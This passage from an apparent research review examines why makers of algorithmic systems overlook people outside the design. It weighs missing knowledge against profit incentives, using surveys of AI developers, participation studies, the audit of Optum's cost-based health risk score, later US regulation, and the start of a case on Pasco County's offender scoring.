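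### When the company knows and does nothing

All of this assumes that makers would act differently if they knew more. The rival explanation uses the economic concept of an externality, a harm or benefit to people who had no part in the decision that caused it. A factory may measure its river pollution accurately and still keep polluting because the harm falls on people downstream.

In *Questioning the assumptions behind fairness solutions*, Overdorf, Kulynych and colleagues (2018) criticize much of the field for treating harms as accidents of design, as if a company had picked the wrong objective by mistake and would correct it once given the tools. The company may want the objective it chose. Their example of harm to non-users is Waze, a navigation app that sends drivers down residential streets unsuited to heavy traffic. The app has no explicit way to hear from residents who do not use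 it, but the press had frequently reported the problem, so the company probably knew about it without having to consult them.

Kulynych and colleagues put the two explanations into one framework. A provider has its own utility, U, and an estimate, B̂, of the social benefit, B, which covers everyone the system affects. They first consider an ideal provider that sincerely tries to maximise both U and B̂. It still does harm if B̂ differs from B, for instance because B̂ includes guests on a home-rental site but leaves out neighbours whose rents go up. For one class of utility functions, the loss grows roughly with the square of a small error, so doubling the error roughly quadruples the loss. This ideal provider is similar to the well-meaning makers with a partial theory that Martin and colleagues describe.

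Kulynych and colleagues then consider a provider that has no incentive to care about B, or that profits from pushing costs onto others. Such a provider will not use a better estimate even if given one. They expect the harm to be larger here than when the provider is sincere but has incomplete knowledge. They do not prove this, but the reasoning is sensible enough, since a sincere provider gets some of its estimate right and an indifferent one gives the estimate no weight.

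The lending simulations differ in whether the less harmful policy costs the lender money. Martin and colleagues' lender earns the same from both interventions, so it can choose the less harmful one without losing money, and information alone could tip the decision. That is the most favourable case for their argument, and there is no reason to think it is typical. In Palit and colleagues' simulator, the lender gives up a third of its profit to close the wealth gap. Liu and colleagues' remedy also costs the bank money. A lender could believe either of these results and still keep its old policy to protect its profit.

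Incentives are only part of the explanation. Forrester's managers caused swings in their own inventories even though they had to pay for them. Overdorf and colleagues acknowledge that companies may not know what affected people need, or may lack the means to act on it. They mention Pokémon Go, which offered fewer creatures in rural areas and mostly black neighbourhoods because of imbalances in its map data. Its developer tried to correct this but had difficulty.

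*Rethinking Optimization* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2025) combines systems thinking with the idea of externalities and sorts the causes of unplanned harm into ignorance, error and "immediacy of interests", meaning a preference for quick benefits over long-term effects. Its example of ignorance is an invented company that assigns employees separate times at the water cooler to save minutes, and so loses the casual conversations its work depended on. The company harms itself as well as its staff, so telling it about the problem would probably be enough to end the practice. The scheme does not obviously cover a company that knowingly profits for years from lasting harm to others, the case that worries Overdorf and colleagues most.

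Ignorance and weak incentives can both explain the same company's behavior, because finding things out costs money. A vendor that will never pay for a child's month in foster care has little reason to pay for the interviews that would reveal it. An interviewer would find that the designers really had not thought of the child, but the cause would be the contract. A consultation that the vendor could ignore would therefore not help much, though a court ruling or a clause in the county's tender might.

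One could tell whether missing knowledge or incentives caused a harm by what a company does after learning of it. If missing knowledge was the cause, the company should change the product even at some expense and without outside pressure. If incentives were the cause, it should change the product only when the harm starts to lose it money or customers, or leads to a lawsuit. No simulation can run this test, because its designers decide the simulated lender's knowledge and goals. A simulation also can't establish that affected people would have supplied the missing knowledge. By Martin and colleagues' own premise, affected people's theories are partial too. A resident who sees a patrol car every evening, for example, can't see the records that led police to send it. Researchers have to ask real developers whether they lack this knowledge and whether they look for it.

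## Surveys and interviews on whom developers consult

In *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025), Kallina, Bohné and Singh asked 130 people who work on AI systems whom their system affected and whom they had involved in developing it. The answers roughly indicate how often companies leave out peripheral stakeholders, which Martin and colleagues did not count. Thirty-two percent said their system affected people who did not use it, but only 11% had involved such people. For the general public, the figures were 28% and 4%. At least some developers therefore know their product affects outsiders but do not consult them.

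The survey used the category "affected non-users", meaning people who are affected by a system but do not operate it. This includes both defendants and their children, so a vendor that interviewed only defendants would count as having involved affected non-users. The share of developers who consult families is therefore probably below 11%.

### What guidance recommends and what companies do

Kallina and colleagues first read 56 documents in which 29 organisations, including UNESCO and Amnesty International, recommend involving stakeholders in AI development. They left out companies' own guidance because they wanted to compare companies with an outside standard. Twenty-six organisations recommend involvement to give affected people more power over decisions, and 26 recommend it to understand the setting in which a system will operate. Fewer mention anticipating risks (22), public trust (16)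 or public scrutiny (15). Some of the documents recommend letting outsiders help choose the problem to be solved. The Montreal Declaration, for instance, calls for citizens to deliberate on the objectives of AI systems and the limits of their use.

The survey respondents had more ordinary reasons for involving people. Each answered about one system they had worked on, so that they would report what they had done rather than what they considered good practice. The most common motives were understanding stakeholders' needs (58%) and concerns (52%), making the system easier to use (48%) and meeting customers' expectations (41%). Only 28% chose legal requirements, but those who did gave them high priority. Just 11% wanted to give agency to the people the system would affect.

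Kallina and colleagues treat the four leading motives as commercial. This is fair for usability and customer expectations, but the answer option about understanding needs mentions only "stakeholders", so a team that chose it could have had families in mind. The choice of participants better supports the commercial reading, since 58% of respondents had involved typical end users and 23% had involved domain experts.

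Respondents most often named the developer team (44%), top executives (35%) and in-house lawyers (35%) when asked who decides whom to involve. Far fewer named the staff whose job is to think about the people the system affects: 14% named a person responsible for ethics, and 9% named a user experience researcher, who studies how people use a product.

Developers also tend to involve outsiders late. The usual methods were prototype tests (42%) and usability tests (41%), which require something already built. Kallina and colleagues interviewed ten of the respondents at length, and eight said that most outside involvement came in the later stages. None of the ten had worked out a system's objectives jointly with its intended users or with affected non-users. Nearly all said that their own management or a customer's had given them the objective. In the pretrial case, families involved this late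 would see the score only after the vendor had chosen its target variable.

Three of the ten interviewees used outside opinion to check whether an objective was worth pursuing. This gives outsiders a chance to stop a bad objective, but not to propose a better one. Ten interviews are too few to show that setting objectives jointly with outsiders is rare across the industry. But the interviewees had volunteered for further research on stakeholder involvement, so they were probably more likely than their colleagues to have tried it.

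### Fourteen people who involved non-users

The survey's percentages stand for small numbers of people:

| Group | Expected an effect on the group | Of these, involved it | Did not report an effect | Of these, involved it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affected non-users | 42 | 6 (14%) | 88 | 8 (9%) |
| General public | 37 | 3 (8%) | 93 | 2 (2%) |

Kallina and colleagues compared the two rates in each row with a t-test, which estimates how easily chance alone could produce such a difference. Neither difference was statistically significant, and they conclude that developers rarely involve affected communities without commercial importance, even when the developers expect to affect them. Elsewhere they make the stronger claim that involvement was independent of impact.

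The test cannot support the stronger claim. For affected non-users, a rough 95% interval for the difference in involvement rates runs from 7 percentage points lower to 17 points higher, so expecting an effect might make no difference or might more than double the rate. For the general public, the rate was nearly four times as high among respondents who expected an effect, but only five respondents had involved the public. With so few cases, a null result mostly shows that the survey was too small to answer the question.

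The weaker conclusion needs no test, since 36 of the 42 respondents who said that their system affected non-users had not involved any. This count is more informative than comparing the 32% who reported affected non-users with the 11% who involved them, because most of the 11% are not among the 32%. Eight people reported involving affected non-users without having said that their system affected any. They may have found out through the consultation that it would not, or they may have read the two questions differently, but either way the answers contain some noise.

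The researchers also used a convenience sample, meaning they took the people they could reach. They recruited 99 of the 130 through Prolific, a paid study platform, and the rest mainly through their own online networks. Prolific had no filter for AI practitioners, so they filtered for related skills such as coding and added screening questions. They also removed two people who finished in under four minutes, when the median was 22. A quarter of those who remained had less than a year's experience, and 84% lived in Europe. The 11% therefore can't be taken as the share of AI companies that consult non-users.

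It is unclear whether the responses overstate or understate how often stakeholders were involved. The invitation mentioned stakeholder involvement, so it probably attracted people who care about it, and respondents may have wanted to look conscientious. Both would make involvement seem more common than it is. But respondents may also have been unaware of some consultation. A junior programmer may never hear that a colleague interviewed residents before the contract was signed, and more than a third of the systems were for internal use by a customer organisation, which might have held its own consultation. Kallina and colleagues relied on what respondents remembered and did not check project records.

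### Reasons from software firms and AI labs

Müller, Hussain and Grundy (2022), in *So who is impacted anyway*, asked seven software professionals how they identify indirect stakeholders. They showed each participant a newspaper article about Robert Williams, whom American police arrested after a facial recognition system wrongly identified him as a wanted man. Six of the seven agreed that the industry needs to deal better with the problem, though reading the article probably encouraged that answer.

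Their accounts of their own work are more useful. A product manager said that the industry pursues revenue and forgets indirect stakeholders for the sake of technology, and conceded that inclusiveness is expensive. A requirements engineer, whose job includes finding out what people need from a system, recalled technical experts rejecting her methods as "academic". A systems engineer thought that involving indirect stakeholders was often unrealistic and wanted government to protect them, though he admitted that some communities have little representation in government.

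By contrast, two business analysts in more strictly regulated industries said that their customers usually know about indirect stakeholders. They added that overlooking these people can leave a system's requirements incomplete and lead to expensive changes later. So some firms have a commercial reason to consider people other than users, at least when the customer will have to pay for those changes.

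Most of the seven knew of no standard or guideline for finding indirect stakeholders. They used general techniques such as brainstorming, interviews and personas, which are invented profiles of typical users. Müller and colleagues note that a team can only interview people it has already identified, and that these people may not mention the ones it has missed. For example, a vendor could interview every judge and prosecutor in the county about whom the risk score affects and never hear about the grandmother who takes in three children.

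The seven came from the researchers' own networks. Most worked in telecommunications, and not all built machine learning systems. For *Going public*, Groves, Peppin and colleagues (2023) interviewed nine practitioners at commercial AI labs of various sizes and three outside experts between September 2022 and January 2023. Most could list participatory methods but had little to say about using them. They most often mentioned asking outside specialists for feedback on a product's design or usability.

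Groves and colleagues infer that labs probably make little use of participation, since most of the interviewees were chosen for their interest in it. Secrecy may partly explain why they reported so little of it. One interviewee worried that publishing a method would give away intellectual property, and three did not let the researchers quote them. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going public* (2023), a longer discussion paper on the same research, notes that major AI companies nevertheless increasingly call for public participation.

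The lab employees said participation was expensive and was nobody's job. Many lacked the training to work with community groups. One considered participation less urgent than making language models truthful. Another had enough money for a project, but the company then told the team to "go back and get a different answer" from the participants.

A vendor that sells a pretrial score to a county knows which courthouse will use it and can work out roughly whom it will affect. This is harder for a lab that trains a general-purpose language model, because the lab doesn't know whether a county, for example, will later use it to summarise arrest reports. One interviewee described a project that brought members of the public together to discuss the benefits and harms of AI models in general. The discussion lacked focus, and the company did not think it had a useful effect. Groves and colleagues conclude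 that participation works best when people can discuss a specific use.

By this reasoning, the company that adapts a general model for a courthouse is better placed to consult families than the lab that trained it. But the company may not be able to act on what they say, because the lab has already made many of the decisions. The interviews ended about two months after ChatGPT's release, so they are poor evidence of what labs do now.

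### Projects that set out to involve people

Academic projects also tend to limit what participants can influence, though many have no product to sell. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 80 research papers that reported using participatory methods to design an AI system. All 80 projects let participants shape the user interface. Only eight involved them in shaping the system's scope and purpose, and eight let them comment on the model itself, such as its features, objective or decision thresholds.

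Project leaders chose most of the participants in 74 projects, often based on what they assumed about a person's background. Three projects kept community members involved throughout. Of the 68 that collected people's preferences or values, 57 did so only once.

None of the 80 projects let participants rule out AI, partly because of how the researchers found the papers. A team that talked to defendants' families and decided to send court reminders instead of building a score would probably not have published a paper about designing an AI system. The other figures do not have this problem, and since the review covers only projects that described themselves as participatory, ordinary projects seem unlikely to do better.

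Delgado and colleagues also interviewed 12 of the papers' authors. One, who had worked on a system for allocating resources, said the team started with the people it could easily contact and left out those it most wanted to benefit. Another, who worked on social welfare, described children as stakeholders with no agency because the law doesn't consider them capable of making decisions. A defendant's child would be in the same position even if the county invited the family.

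*Power and Public Participation in AI* (Corbett, Denton and Erete, 2023) also reviewed participatory projects. According to Kallina and colleagues, the review found a similar pattern, in which participants had little authority. Ajmani and colleagues cite the same review for projects in which researchers tried to "fix" participants' opinions instead of engaging with them. For example, a resident might object that the county should not have bought the risk score, and only get an explanation of how the score works.

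### Data workers, activists and the families of defendants

Developers can report whom they left out, but they can't say what being left out is like. For their study of secondary stakeholders, Ajmani and colleagues interviewed three researchers, three developers, three activists and three data workers (people who label, moderate or contribute the material that companies train models on). The team judged people's relationship to AI by three successive ideals: being informed, being able to consent, and having agency, meaning some capacity to shape the outcome.

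The data workers often lacked all three. Katie (the names are pseudonyms) was paid to label images. She stopped when she noticed that she was tagging photographs of border crossings for a purpose she might oppose, and later became an activist for data workers' rights. Fiona took a job as a content moderator after seeing some sample material, and then had to watch gruesome videos from a war in her home country. Sabrina, a volunteer moderator, knew that her work was training language models and objected to this, but could refuse only by leaving her online community.

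The practitioners wanted to treat people better but found this difficult to do on a large scale. One developer of public-sector tools asked for longer projects because they needed time to talk to people who understood the services. A researcher who trained models on public datasets wrote articles to inform the people whose writing the datasets contained, but could not tell whether the articles reached them.

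Families of decision subjects differ from the data workers, activists and practitioners. Data workers can withhold something companies need, although they may lose their pay or their community, while a defendant's children supply nothing to the risk score that they could withhold. Activists have taken up the subject and know how to speak about it in public, but a family may not know that a score exists. Practitioners are already inside a project. Ajmani and colleagues count parents affected by child welfare algorithms as primary stakeholders, so they did not recruit them for a study of secondary stakeholders.

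Consent is also an awkward ideal for the pretrial case. A data worker can turn down a task without preventing others from doing it, but a bail ruling concerns the defendant, the victim and the neighbours at once. If each of them could refuse the use of a score, any one of them could decide for everyone. It makes more sense to ask what influence they should have over the rules for using the score.

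One finding that does carry over is that Sabrina was well informed but still had no say. A county can likewise explain the score to every family without giving any of them influence over it.

### When consultation is only for show

Planners argued about empty consultation long before AI. *A Ladder Of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) ranked forms of citizen involvement on eight rungs, by how much power they give people. The examples in the table apply these rungs to the pretrial score.

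| Rung | Arnstein's grouping | A possible example |
|---|---|---|
| 8. Citizen control | Citizen power | A residents' body runs the pretrial programme |
| 7. Delegated power | Citizen power | Residents hold most seats on the board that approves the score |
| 6. Partnership | Citizen power | Families and the county negotiate the target variable |
| 5. Placation | Tokenism | A defendant's mother joins a panel that can only advise |
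| 4. Consultation | Tokenism | The vendor surveys families |
| 3. Informing | Tokenism | The county hands out a leaflet about the score |
| 2. Therapy | Non-participation | The county sends families who complain to a class on responsibility |
| 1. Manipulation | Non-participation | The county picks friendly residents and advertises their approval |

Arnstein counted placation as tokenism because the people in power still make the decision. She accepted that consultation can be a legitimate step towards fuller participation, but called it a "sham" when citizens have no assurance that officials will consider their ideas. She also warned that people who receive information late in planning have little chance to influence a programme. The prototype tests in Kallina and colleagues' survey would mostly reach consultation, the fourth rung of Arnstein's ladder.

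Later writers make the same complaint about AI. *The Right to AI* argues that traditional AI practice informs or consults users at best. *The urban right to AI* (2026) places many "participatory" initiatives, including user surveys, one-off consultations and transparency reports, on the middle rungs of the ladder, where participation is token. Both papers make conceptual arguments that rely on earlier research, so they don't add new evidence of how often companies do this.

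Critics call it participation-washing when an organisation takes credit for involving people who had no real influence. Someone interviewed by Groves and colleagues parodied the attitude: "Oh, yeah, we talked to some Black people. And they said it's fine." In *Power to the People?*, Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022) describe a much older and harsher example, in which colonial governments claimed legitimacy by involving local people in governance while obliging them to follow colonial rules.

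Delgado and colleagues argue that token consultation can leave people worse off than no consultation, because it can reinforce existing power relations or take the place of something more meaningful. For instance, if an advocacy group asked the county for a board that could reject the score, the county could answer that it had already consulted families, and point to a meeting where they saw the finished screen.

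Several of Delgado and colleagues' interviewees defended limited participation. One admitted that "participatory" often meant two hours, but argued that this was better than nothing. Data & Society's *Democratizing AI* cites evidence from several fields that well-run public participation can improve a project or lead organisers to drop a harmful one. That evidence concerns participation with some influence over decisions, so it only partly supports a two-hour session.

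Still, two hours can be enough to catch a mistake that the makers would want to correct themselves. A defendant's brother might notice that the score treats someone who arrived an hour late as having missed court. He needs no formal power to get this changed if the vendor also wants accurate labels. Limited consultation is much less useful for changing a goal the makers intend to keep. The brother would get less far by arguing that the county should spend the money on bus fares, because he would be disagreeing with the decision-makers about the project's purpose.

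None of these studies counted the errors that small consultations caught, or tested whether such consultations made it harder for people to gain real influence later, so how often either happens is unknown. Until someone does that research, it seems reasonable to hold the two-hour session but forbid the county to describe it as community approval.

Ranking methods by name on the ladder can also mislead. Groves and colleagues put surveys at the bottom, workshops in the middle and citizens' juries, in which members of the public hear evidence and deliberate, near the top. They place community-based system dynamics, the method Martin and colleagues favour for teaching affected people to build models, among the token forms. But a lab can ignore a citizens' jury, and a county could promise to abide by a survey. The upper rungs also don't specify which citizens get the power, so a board of neighbours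 with full control over the score could still overlook the defendants' children.

### Ignorance, cost and conflicting incentives

The 36 respondents who expected to affect non-users and did not involve them must have known that such people existed. They may well not have known what the effects would be, which Martin and colleagues think outsiders could help explain. The 88 respondents who reported no effect on non-users may include some whose systems really affect only users and others whose systems have effects the makers never thought of. Kallina and colleagues had no independent assessment of the systems, so they could not distinguish between these cases.

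Cost is an obstacle to consultation, and probably a larger one for families than for users. A vendor can test a screen with judges during working hours. To interview relatives, it has to find them, earn their trust and perhaps pay for childcare. One of Groves and colleagues' interviewees stressed that companies have to make this investment before they need anything from people. But companies already spend money on consulting users and experts, so cost is unlikely to be the only obstacle.

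The interviews give the most direct evidence of conflicting incentives. Eight of Kallina and colleagues' ten interviewees said that their organisation's commercial interests could conflict with what stakeholders told them, and seven said the same of managers' or colleagues' personal beliefs. In the wider survey, 23% named the company's attitude as a barrier. One interviewee who had identified serious risks to a vulnerable group said that management cared only about the company's reputation and would "do a bit" once bad press threatened its numbers. By this account, the company knew about the risks but waited for a financial reason to act, as one would expect if harm to outsiders cost it nothing.

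However, most of these interviewees were not senior managers, and many wanted more stakeholder involvement than their companies allowed, so they may have been quick to blame the people above them. A manager might reply that the county, as the customer, is responsible for its defendants' families. The systems engineer in Müller and colleagues' study similarly left the matter to government.

Academic projects also kept participants away from the main decisions, so profit can't be the whole explanation either. Researchers on these projects told Delgado and colleagues about pressure to publish, short-term funding and tenure requirements. These incentives would remain even without the profit motive.

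If incentives affect whom companies involve, regulation should make a difference. Kallina and colleagues found that developers involved their legal team about twice as often when building systems for regulated industries as for unregulated ones (59% against 29%). They also involved affected non-users more often (17% against 5%), but this difference was not significant after correction for 15 comparisons, so it remains unclear whether regulation increases their involvement. Developers in regulated industries did not involve the general public more often.

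A field experiment could separate the three causes better than another survey. Researchers could give some vendors a list of people their product affects, and give others the same list along with willing interviewees and the money to pay them. If the list alone led vendors to consult more people, they had lacked awareness. If vendors consulted more people only when they also received the interviewees and money, cost was the main obstacle. A vendor that turned down free interviews, or held them and ignored the results, would more likely have a conflicting interest. The experiment would also record what the excluded people said and whether the product changed in response, which none of these studies did.

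## An audit of a health care algorithm that used cost to measure need

American hospitals run "high-risk care management" programmes for people with complex illnesses. Patients get extra primary care appointments and more attention from dedicated nurses. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals use software that scores patients to help decide who gets a place. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one widely used product and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. This is the main case in Martin and colleagues' companion paper, and there is enough data on it to check part of their argument.

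Optum, a division of the insurer UnitedHealth Group, sells the product, Impact Pro, to hospitals, according to Government Technology's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm*. The hospital pays for the score and its doctors use it. The patients are decision subjects and, like defendants, they are peripheral because they neither buy the score nor use it.

### What the score decided and whom it missed

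The hospital in the study scored its patients whenever the programme enrolled people. It automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for enrolment. For patients above the 55th percentile, it sent their primary care doctors background information and asked whether the patients would benefit from the programme.

Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white insured patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. They also had the algorithm's input data, the quantity it predicted and the patients' later medical records. Outside auditors rarely get all of this.

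They asked whether the same score meant the same thing for both groups. If R is the score and Y is some later outcome, a score is unbiased in this sense when

E[Y | R, white] = E[Y | R, Black]

or in words, when white and Black patients with equal scores have the same outcome on average. The answer depended on the choice of Y. When Y was the next year's medical costs, the two sides were roughly equal. In the top 5% of scores, for example, Black patients cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. When Y was health, they were far apart. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function, cholesterol and anaemia at equal scores. Going by earlier studies, the difference in diabetes severity alone implies a 30% difference in the death rate.

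The researchers then simulated closing this gap by replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients from below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The share of Black patients among those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The second figure has become the study's best-known result, but it is better read as a measure of the gap than as a forecast. The simulation used the patients' actual health, which no algorithm can know in advance. It also swapped patients in only one direction, which meant that sick white patients who had scored below the cut-off stayed there.

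Optum replied that the cost model was only one of many things a hospital should consider, and that the most important was the doctor's knowledge of the patient. Morse's *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm* quotes the company calling the researchers' conclusions "misleading". In the study, doctors corrected very little of the bias, though they could have corrected much of it. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random from the same score bands would have given 18.3%, and the difference was not statistically significant in the researchers' own test. Picking those with the most predicted illness within each band would have given 26.9%.

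### Two patients with the same illnesses

Impact Pro predicted a patient's total medical costs for the coming year from the previous year's insurance claims, and it did not use race. Hospitals treated the prediction as a measure of need, so cost was the proxy label.

Suppose two women each have four chronic conditions, including diabetes and kidney disease. One has paid sick leave and lives near the hospital, so she sees a specialist every few months. The other is paid by the hour and lives two bus rides away, so she skips the specialist and renews her prescriptions when she can. In this simplified version, the model predicts that each woman's care will cost what it did last year, and the programme accepts anyone whose predicted cost is above $8,000.

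| | Easy access to care | Poor access to care |
|---|---|---|
| Chronic conditions | 4 | 4 |
| Cost last year | $9,000 | $7,200 |
| Predicted cost (the score) | $9,000 | $7,200 |
| Actual cost next year | $9,000 | $7,200 |
| Place on the programme | Yes | No |

The model predicts both patients' costs perfectly, but only one gets a place, even though they are equally ill. The other would get a place only if the model overestimated her spending. A developer who checks predictions against costs will therefore find nothing wrong. Removing race from the data would not help, because the data never included race.

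The $1,800 gap in the example is close to the real one. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients. Black patients had lower costs for specialists and inpatient surgery, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Simple averages would have hidden the gap, because care for Black patients in the sample cost 12% more overall, but they had 58% more active illnesses.

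### Which premise failed

In Martin and colleagues' reconstruction, the causal theory behind the label is that patients with more complex needs, whatever their background, will have spent more on health care in the past, and that nothing else affects what they spend. Hospitals also assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most from the programme.

The theory is right that sicker patients cost more on average, but wrong that their background makes no difference. Obermeyer and colleagues give two kinds of reason. Poor patients face barriers to care even when they have insurance, such as transport, childcare and jobs they cannot leave during the day. Race can also affect care directly, through discrimination or distrust. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a white doctor. Patients assigned to a Black doctor took up more of the recommended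 preventive care.

The audit measured who missed out on a place in the program. It did not test the hospitals' premise that the neediest patients benefit most, and how much health the patients who missed out lost is unknown.

Martin and colleagues inferred the makers' theory from the product and cite no record of what people at Optum believed. The makers may have believed the theory, or they may have known it was wrong and used costs because costs were in the claims data and hospitals wanted cost predictions.

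### What happened when the label changed

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way, again without race, and changed only the label. The first predicted total costs, the second predicted avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. The table describes the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

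| Label | Black patients in the group | Share of all patients' total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients, from 14.1% to 26.7%. The 26.7% figure is a more realistic estimate of what a better product could do than the 46.5% in the simulation.

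Care management saves money mainly by preventing emergencies, while spending on primary care and home help goes up. A hospital that wants savings therefore has the strongest incentive to find avoidable costs. The column for avoidable costs shows that the model trained on total costs was not the best at finding them, and the model trained on illness found almost as many. Total cost looks like a poor basis for choosing whom to enrol, even for a buyer interested only in money.

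After finishing their analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated it on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients across the country. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The two teams then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cautions that the original findings come from one algorithm at one medical centre. The manufacturer's replication removes most of the doubt about whether they hold beyond that centre, but not about whether they hold for other vendors' algorithms.

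The new label is still a proxy, because a count of recorded conditions misses those that nobody has diagnosed. Someone who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed kidney disease, for example. If the woman with poor access had only three of her four conditions on file, she would still rank below the other patient. The audit also misses undiagnosed conditions, so the true gap in health may be larger than the one it measured.

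### Would Black patients have caught it?

Martin and colleagues write that the harm could likely have been avoided if African American community members had taken part equitably in formulating the problem. This is their judgement about the case, and they do not test it.

The argument for involving patients in development is that they know why they don't spend money on care. A woman who has put off a specialist visit because she would lose a day's pay is well placed to object, even if she knows no statistics, when someone proposes to measure her need by her bills. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms*, also use the Optum case to introduce their advice on fairer models, and recommend developing predictive algorithms with the people they are likely to affect.

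However, the algorithm's makers could have learned about unequal access from published research, without consulting patients. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that researchers had known for at least two decades that Black patients receive less care than white patients with the same needs. Developers may find published research easier to ignore than a patient in the room, but Martin and colleagues' argument is about missing knowledge, not persuasion.

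The auditors also used statistics to find the fault and largely correct it, and their paper describes no consultation with patients. Some of their findings would have been hard for any patient to see, because they depended on comparing thousands of people with the same score. A patient could have objected that bills are a bad measure of illness, if somebody had told her that the algorithm used them that way, but she could not have known that this would produce a gap of one chronic condition at the 97th percentile.

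The most serious difficulty is that the buyers wanted to predict costs. Hospitals had begun signing contracts under which they, instead of the insurer, bear some of the financial risk of expensive patients. UnitedHealth said in a statement quoted by Government Technology that the model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". Patients who objected to using cost as the label might have been told the same thing. *Introducing the Team Card* (2025) similarly traces the bias to how the problem is defined, and whether that definition prioritizes cutting costs or widening access.

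Incentives don't fully explain the use of cost. Non-profit hospitals, academic groups and government agencies built similar cost-based tools, and the Society of Actuaries judged the ten most widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost. This looks more like an industry habit than a decision to sacrifice Black patients for profit. The manufacturer also began working on a new label before the study was published, which suggests that it had not understood the problem earlier. But it knew that a critical paper was likely to appear, so it was under some outside pressure to change.

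Records from when Optum chose the label would be the best evidence of whether consulting patients could have helped. If nobody raised unequal access to care, a patient could have pointed it out. If somebody did raise it and a manager replied that hospitals were paying for cost predictions, a patient would probably have received the same reply.

Such records would not show whether involving patients works better than simpler ways of giving developers the same knowledge. To test this, researchers could give several development teams the same claims data and the same brief from a hospital. Some teams would meet Black patients before choosing a label, some would read a short summary of the research on access, some would see their first model's results broken down by race and health, and the rest would get no help. If Martin and colleagues are right, the teams that met patients should reject total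 cost as the label more often than the teams without help. If the summary worked just as well, involving patients would be one of several ways to prevent this harm. If every team kept total cost whenever the brief set lower spending as the goal, the buyer's goal would be the main cause.

Without that evidence, "likely" is too strong. If the makers had been willing to change the label, patients who were told about it could have prevented the harm. So could a literature search or a comparison of health by race.

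### Vendors and regulators since 2019

On 25 October 2019, the day the study appeared in *Science*, New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth, telling it to show that Impact Pro was not racially discriminatory or stop using it. The researchers said they were working unpaid with the manufacturer to put the improvements into a future version. The 84% reduction therefore comes from a test, not from patients' experience after a release.

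Other vendors checked their own products. Milliman, an actuarial firm, acknowledged in 2020 that most risk scores predict cost instead of illness, and that lower-income people's conditions may never be recorded in claims data. It also said that using past costs as an input does not always improve predictions and may introduce bias. Milliman tested its models on Medicare data, but a vendor's own tests are weaker evidence than an audit by outsiders.

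*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) uses the same case to study how the choice of inputs, as well as the label, affects which patients a score selects. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) presents a method that identified the least biased of the three labels from a sample of 1,024 patients. A vendor no longer needs millions of records to find this fault, but it does need to know patients' race and have a better label for comparison.

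KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that many hospitals and medical specialties have stopped using tools that adjust for race. That reform would not have fixed Impact Pro, which already left race out.

In 2024, a US federal rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act barred health care providers from discriminating through "patient care decision support tools". Fierce Healthcare's *HHS restores nondiscrimination protections, expands provisions to telehealth, AI* lists risk prediction and the allocation of resources among the uses the rule covers. Both closely fit a score like Impact Pro. A court struck down parts of the rule in October 2025, but the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) said those parts concerned gender identity.

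In July 2026, HHS ended liability for disparate impact under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which forbids racial discrimination in programmes that receive federal money. Disparate impact, the kind of harm the audit found, is harm that falls more heavily on one group whether or not anyone intended it. HHS will still consider statistical disparities, but only as evidence of intentional discrimination. It would be hard to infer intent from a model that excludes race and predicts costs equally well for both groups. LeadingAge, an association of aged-care providers, notes that the change applies only to Title VI. The Section 1557 rule therefore remains, but it is unclear how far HHS will apply it to unintended disparities.

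Hospitals will also be entitled to less information. Since January 2025, certified health record software that offers a predictive tool has had to give users 31 facts about the tool, including its intended use, its training data and how its developer validated it. In October 2026, the federal health technology office, ONC, issued a rule that removes this requirement and developers' duty to manage the tools' risks, as Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) explains. Most of the rule takes effect in late December 2026, and the rest on 1 January 2027. The 31 facts went to the software's users, so patients would have had to ask their hospital for them. But a doctor who read them could still have noticed that a score for medical need actually predicted costs.

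## Case reports of harm to families and others outside the design

The health care audit had data on the patients an algorithm scored but none on the people who lived with them. Court files, official inquiries and newspaper interviews sometimes describe how a decision affected the whole household. They cover few people, mostly those who complained, so nobody can calculate a rate of harm from them. But they can show in some detail how a system came to affect someone who had no part in designing it, what that person knew, and what the makers did when they found out.

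### Relatives on the doorstep in Pasco County

Chris Nocco became sheriff of Pasco County, Florida, in 2011 and reorganised his office around "intelligence-led policing", which concentrates officers on the people and places that analysts expect to produce the most crime. The Pasco Sheriff’s Office's *Intelligence-Led Policing Manual* (2018) contains the formula behind its list of "prolific offenders". To qualify, a person needed at least two arrests for offences such as burglary, car theft or robbery. The office then scored the person's last three years in the county:

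| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Arrest for homicide, trafficking, racketeering or a violent crime with a firearm | 5 |
| Arrest for another violent crime, or for an armed or aggravated burglary or car theft | 4 |
| Arrest for any other burglary or car theft | 3 |
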